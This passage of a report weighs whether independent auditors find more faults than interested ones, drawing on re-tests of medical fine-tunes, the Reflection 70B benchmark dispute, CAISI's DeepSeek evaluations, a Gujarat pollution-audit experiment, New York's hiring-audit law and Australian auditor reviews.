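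The shortage is less serious for the hospital's tool than for the most advanced models. Researchers outside the large companies can practise on small open-weight models. Many of the judgements in this audit need a pharmacist rather than an AI specialist, and a pharmacist from another hospital is unlikely to own shares in the developer.

### Independence and competence

An independent auditor may still be bad at the job. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade for a badly designed audit amounts to "well-attested irrelevance". Judges from other model families also make mistakes, as Llama Guard did when it marked one-letter answers from Qwen models as unsafe.

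Skill can outweigh independence. Suppose, for illustration, that an internal reviewer finds 80% of serious faults but, under pressure from managers, reports only 60% of those. The hospital would hear about 48% of the faults. An outsider who reports everything they find would tell the hospital about fewer faults if they found only 40%, but more if they found 70%. A hospital should therefore ask for evidence of skill as well as a declaration of interests.

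Independent auditors can have their own biases. One who builds a reputation by exposing dangerous products may be too quick to call a harmless wording change a safety failure. Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations include no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor who flagged everything would do very well in them. But their protocol requires auditors whose performance has been measured to report the smallest fault they can reliably detect and how often they flag a sound system. The hospital's auditor could get both figures from the blind test described earlier, on copies with planted omissions.

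## Field evidence on whether independence changes what audits find

To judge how much to discount a company's tests of its own model, readers need cases where an interested party and an outsider examined the same thing. In most such cases involving adapted open-weight models, an outsider re-tested a published claim. The strongest evidence on the effect of incentives comes from a randomised experiment on factories in India.

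### Medical models against their own base models

Several research groups have trained open-weight models further on medical text and reported better results on medical questions. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven of these models, each with the base model it was trained from, on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams and courses.

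The best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another, so Jeong and colleagues searched for a good prompt for each model separately, using practice questions to test up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples. To allow for chance, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times and recalculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a win or a loss only if the resulting 95% interval excluded zero.

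The table gives the results from prompts that included three worked examples. The last row comes from the group's extended study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), which covered ten medical models and added questions about real clinical notes.

| Test | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
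| Medical knowledge, model writes its answer freely | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge, model can only pick a listed letter | 11.2% | 74.1% | 14.7% |
| Clinical notes | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Many of the losses in the first row probably came from how the models formatted their answers. An ambiguous answer counted as wrong, and restricting the models to the listed letters removed more than half of the losses while barely changing the wins. Even so, only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without worked examples, and its absolute accuracy was low. Most of the medical models were trained on PubMed, a public database of research articles that was probably already in the base models' training data.

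In the extended study, the researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test tasks. The medical models then did 1.6% better on average on medical knowledge, but no better on clinical notes. The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to newer medical models.

The finding about method has held up better. With no worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of the fair comparisons. When Jeong and colleagues tuned the prompt only for the medical model and ignored chance, the same models won 70.5%. The jump is less dramatic than it looks, because ignoring chance also eliminates ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time. But a reader who saw only the second figure would conclude that medical training usually helps.

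The original reports on these models did little to rule out this mistake. Jeong and colleagues checked nine of them, including two on image-reading models. Six compared the medical model with its base model, two partly allowed for sensitivity to prompts, and none tested for statistical significance.

This evidence concerns how to run a comparison rather than who should run it, since the medical models' makers could have used the fair method themselves. But a modifier has little reason to find the best prompt for the base model. The software firm could address this cheaply by asking someone else to tune that prompt.

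The re-testers had commercial interests too. Some worked for Abridge, which sells AI for writing clinical notes and helped fund the first study, and one worked for Mistral. A company like Abridge might welcome a finding that freely available medical models add little. Mistral's interest does not seem to have affected the result, since Mistral's was the only base model that did consistently worse than its medical version. The group published its code, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the work.

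### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it "the world's top open-source model" and credited its performance to a training method that taught it to detect and correct its own mistakes.

Within days, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model did worse than the Llama model it was supposedly based on, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). Shumer replied that the uploaded files were a mixture of several models, and gave selected testers private access to a version running on his side's computers. That version scored better, but Techzine's *Reflection 70B benchmarks were false* reported that it still fell short of the claims. Artificial Analysis could not confirm which model it had reached.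 Users also found signs that the service sometimes passed requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hugging Face staff member clem proposed changing what the model's page said about its performance, in *update the model card to reflect the non-reproducibility of benchmarks*.

About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary published an explanation. His company, Glaive, had supplied the training data and run the service, and Shumer had invested a small amount in Glaive. Chaudhary said a bug in the test code had inflated some of the scores, apologised for a hasty launch and denied using Claude. He also released the weights, the training data and the code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets of scores.

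| Test | Score at launch | Chaudhary's revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.9% | 90.9% |

A bug could plausibly explain the two maths scores, where most of the fall occurred. But the revised figures are also self-reported, and sceptics pointed out that a month was long enough to train a replacement model. If Shumer had published a hash of the internally tested weights on the first day, outsiders could have checked whether the October files were the same. They could test the new files' performance, but without a hash they could not establish what had produced the original scores.

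It made little difference to anyone who had planned to use the model whether the false scores came from fraud or carelessness. Outsiders caught the problem quickly because they could download the weights. The software firm's customers don't have that protection because the firm hasn't published its tool.

Reflection is famous because its scores were wrong, so we can't infer from it how often published scores are wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, checked more systematically by comparing the published scores of eight leading models on a set of hard science questions with results from its own runs. None of the differences was statistically significant. Seven of the published scores came from the developers, and these were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the developers may have exaggerated slightly or not at all.

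This result may differ from the earlier finding that 88% of authors had overstated their models' scores on model cards because the two covered different groups. Epoch AI checked one model each from large developers, who know that outsiders will rerun a famous test within days. The model cards came from a much wider range of uploaders, many of whom nobody was likely to check. The software firm is more like these uploaders than like the large developers.

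### R1 1776

In 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. According to its model card, the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" and still reasons well. Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and language-model judges to measure how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer.

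Perplexity's result would show that the model was willing to answer, but not that its answers were accurate or unbiased, so it would not support the whole claim. A model that answered every question about Taiwan with invented facts, or with the opposite political slant, could do very well on the test because it would not be evading anything.

Outsiders can test the wider claim on the published weights. A fair test would put the same questions, written by the tester rather than Perplexity, to both R1 and R1 1776. People who know the subjects would then check the facts in the answers. The tester should repeat the test in Chinese and English and on quantized copies, since each could give a different result. The tester should also include requests for dangerous help, in case the extra training weakened other refusals.

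The choice of tester would matter here even if the tester had no connection with Perplexity. Someone hoping to embarrass DeepSeek would pick different questions from someone hoping to embarrass Perplexity, and both could call themselves independent of the company under test.

### A government as evaluator

The same difficulty arises when a government tests a foreign company's models. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that models from DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests in tests that used tricks to get around the models' safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

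CAISI does not depend on DeepSeek for money or access, so it would score well on the usual measures of independence. But it belongs to a department that promotes American industry. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes that CAISI produced its report on DeepSeek under a national plan that calls for federal evaluation of foreign AI. The Commerce Secretary greeted the results with "American AI dominates". CAISI's incentive is therefore roughly the opposite of DeepSeek's.

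How much this matters depends on the finding. A small bias cannot explain a gap of 86 percentage points, though the choice of tricks could have widened it. A summary figure leaves more room for judgement. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, an estimate that depends on which benchmarks are averaged and how they are weighted.

Findings that go against an evaluator's interest deserve more trust. In a later report, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model released in December 2025. It also found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, although its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. CAISI cautions in the full report that its robustness tests covered only attacks through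 prompts, not what people can do when they run the model themselves.

The hospital could use such a report to choose a base model, but not in place of tests on the firm's adapted version.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that can show what would have happened if the same tester had worked under different incentives, which none of these cases can. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories must submit a yearly pollution report from a private auditor, whom the factory chooses and pays.

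The system already had safeguards on paper, several of which resemble the remedies now proposed for AI auditors. The state recertified auditors every two years, limited how many factories each team could audit, made factories change auditor after three years and could decertify auditors who cheated. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

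With the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a reformed system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
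4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at factories under the usual system. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's regression results.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
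|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the earlier invented example, an auditor with a stake in the result passed 60% of faulty tools, and one without a stake passed 20%. In Gujarat, auditors passed about 65% of illegal readings under the usual system and 14% under the reform, assuming the repeat measurements were right and no auditor failed a legal reading.

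Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a factory under the reform. This difference did not arise simply because better auditors chose to join the reformed system.

Pollution was also lower at factories under the reform, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the final audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories contributed a lot to the average reduction, which was 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings.

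The share of factories' readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, and even that could be due to chance. The way the regulator punished factories helps explain this. It saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to gain from cutting their pollution, even if they remained above the limit. Honest audits probably changed behaviour only because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

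The experiment cannot show which part of the reform produced the effect, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. If an auditor had a guaranteed fee but nobody repeated the measurements, the factory could pay the auditor on the side for a good report.

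The evidence only hints at the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at reformed factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, but this compares different years, so something else could have changed at the same time. At factories under the usual system, auditors also reported more accurately when a client had recently had a repeat visit. The higher fee did not improve reporting merely by giving audit firms more money, since the same firms continued to report falsely elsewhere.

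The hospital can easily copy the price. At the rates assumed earlier, having clinicians check 500 summaries costs €2,500 before any technical work, so an auditor who offers the whole test for €1,500 is either losing money or not reading the summaries.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools audited for bias and to publish the results.

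The city gave the audits a narrow scope. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that they measure only disparate impact, meaning differences in how a tool treats groups, and only by race and gender. A tool could therefore pass while rejecting most disabled applicants. Employers also make the first decision about whether the law covers their tool. If an employer publishes nothing, an applicant can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law.

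Few employers published anything at first. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, which drew on tips from lawyers and auditors, found results from only five companies. Nobody knows how many should have published, so a compliance rate can't be calculated. The low count is still a reason to be careful with the published audits, because an employer that gets a bad result can drop the tool or stay silent.

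In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City had enforced Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews. The state's team found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies, while the city's had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted most of the recommendations.

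Payment by the employers can't explain the large gap between 17 and one, because neither public body worked for them. The city may have put in less effort, checked less carefully or read the law more leniently. The state also had its own reason to find something, since it was there to criticise the city, and the 17 breaches it found were possible, not proven. The case shows that a reviewer with no financial tie to the companies can still miss most of what another reviewer finds.

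### Financial auditors in Australia

Accounting has had detailed independence rules for much longer than AI has. *Building trust* (2025), a review by Australia's companies regulator, ASIC, examined whether auditors follow those rules. ASIC combined its own records on about 2,900 auditors with public information about their clients, then picked 48 auditors who seemed most likely to have an independence problem.

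ASIC found likely breaches by 15 of the 48 auditors. Nine could not show that they had obeyed the rules on rotating auditors, five had prohibited relationships with clients, and one had sold a client a prohibited service. In the same group, one auditor's association with a client had lasted 36 years, and some firms had earned up to five times as much from a client for other services as for the audit. ASIC chose auditors where it expected problems, so these results don't show the rate of breaches among Australian auditors generally.

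The result about self-reporting is more useful to a hospital. Before the review began, ASIC wrote to auditors and urged them to report their own breaches, but none of the 15 did so before ASIC started asking questions. Australian law requires a lead auditor to sign a declaration of independence for each audit. The hospital should therefore not rely on a signed declaration, and should ask its auditor for facts it can check, such as fees from the firm, other work for the firm and how long they have worked together.

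ASIC has not shown that the breaches led to worse audits. It passed some of the files to another team to find out.

### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in what they varied, and most of them varied several things at once.

| Evidence | What differed | Other explanations for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical models | Prompts and statistics, with the same models | None needed for the effect of method, but the study did not vary who ran the tests |
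| Reflection 70B | Makers' tests and outsiders' tests | Different weights, a bug in the test code |
| Science scores of leading models | Developers' tests and an outsider's | Settings and chance |
| CAISI's reports | Nothing, since there was one evaluator | Not applicable |
| Gujarat | Choice of auditor, pay and checks, assigned at random | Any part of the reform, or a combination |
| New York | City's review and state's review | Effort, skill and reading of the law |
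| Australia | Nothing, since ASIC measured compliance only | Not applicable |

Only the Gujarat experiment shows that changing auditors' incentives changed what they reported. The AI cases are closer to the hospital's situation but can't support that conclusion. The number of cases that reach the public also doesn't show how often models fall far short of their published scores. Suppose outsiders re-test 1,000 fine-tunes and journalists write about the worst five. Readers will see five scandals whether 50 models fell far short or 500 did.

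Whether the Gujarat result applies to AI depends partly on whether someone can check the auditor's work. This is in one respect easier for a model than for a factory, because a second team can run the same weights on the same records with the same settings, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest measurements may disagree. For the claim that at least 99% of summaries list every drug allergy, pharmacists can also usually agree on the right answer.

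In another respect, checking an AI audit is harder. The rules in Gujarat fixed which pollutants to measure and where, so the main way to cheat was to report false numbers, and repeating the measurements exposed this. An AI auditor usually has more freedom, and one who wanted to please the software firm could pick easy records and report the results truthfully. A second team that repeated the test on those records would get the same score, so it would have to draw its own sample from the hospital's patients to catch the problem.
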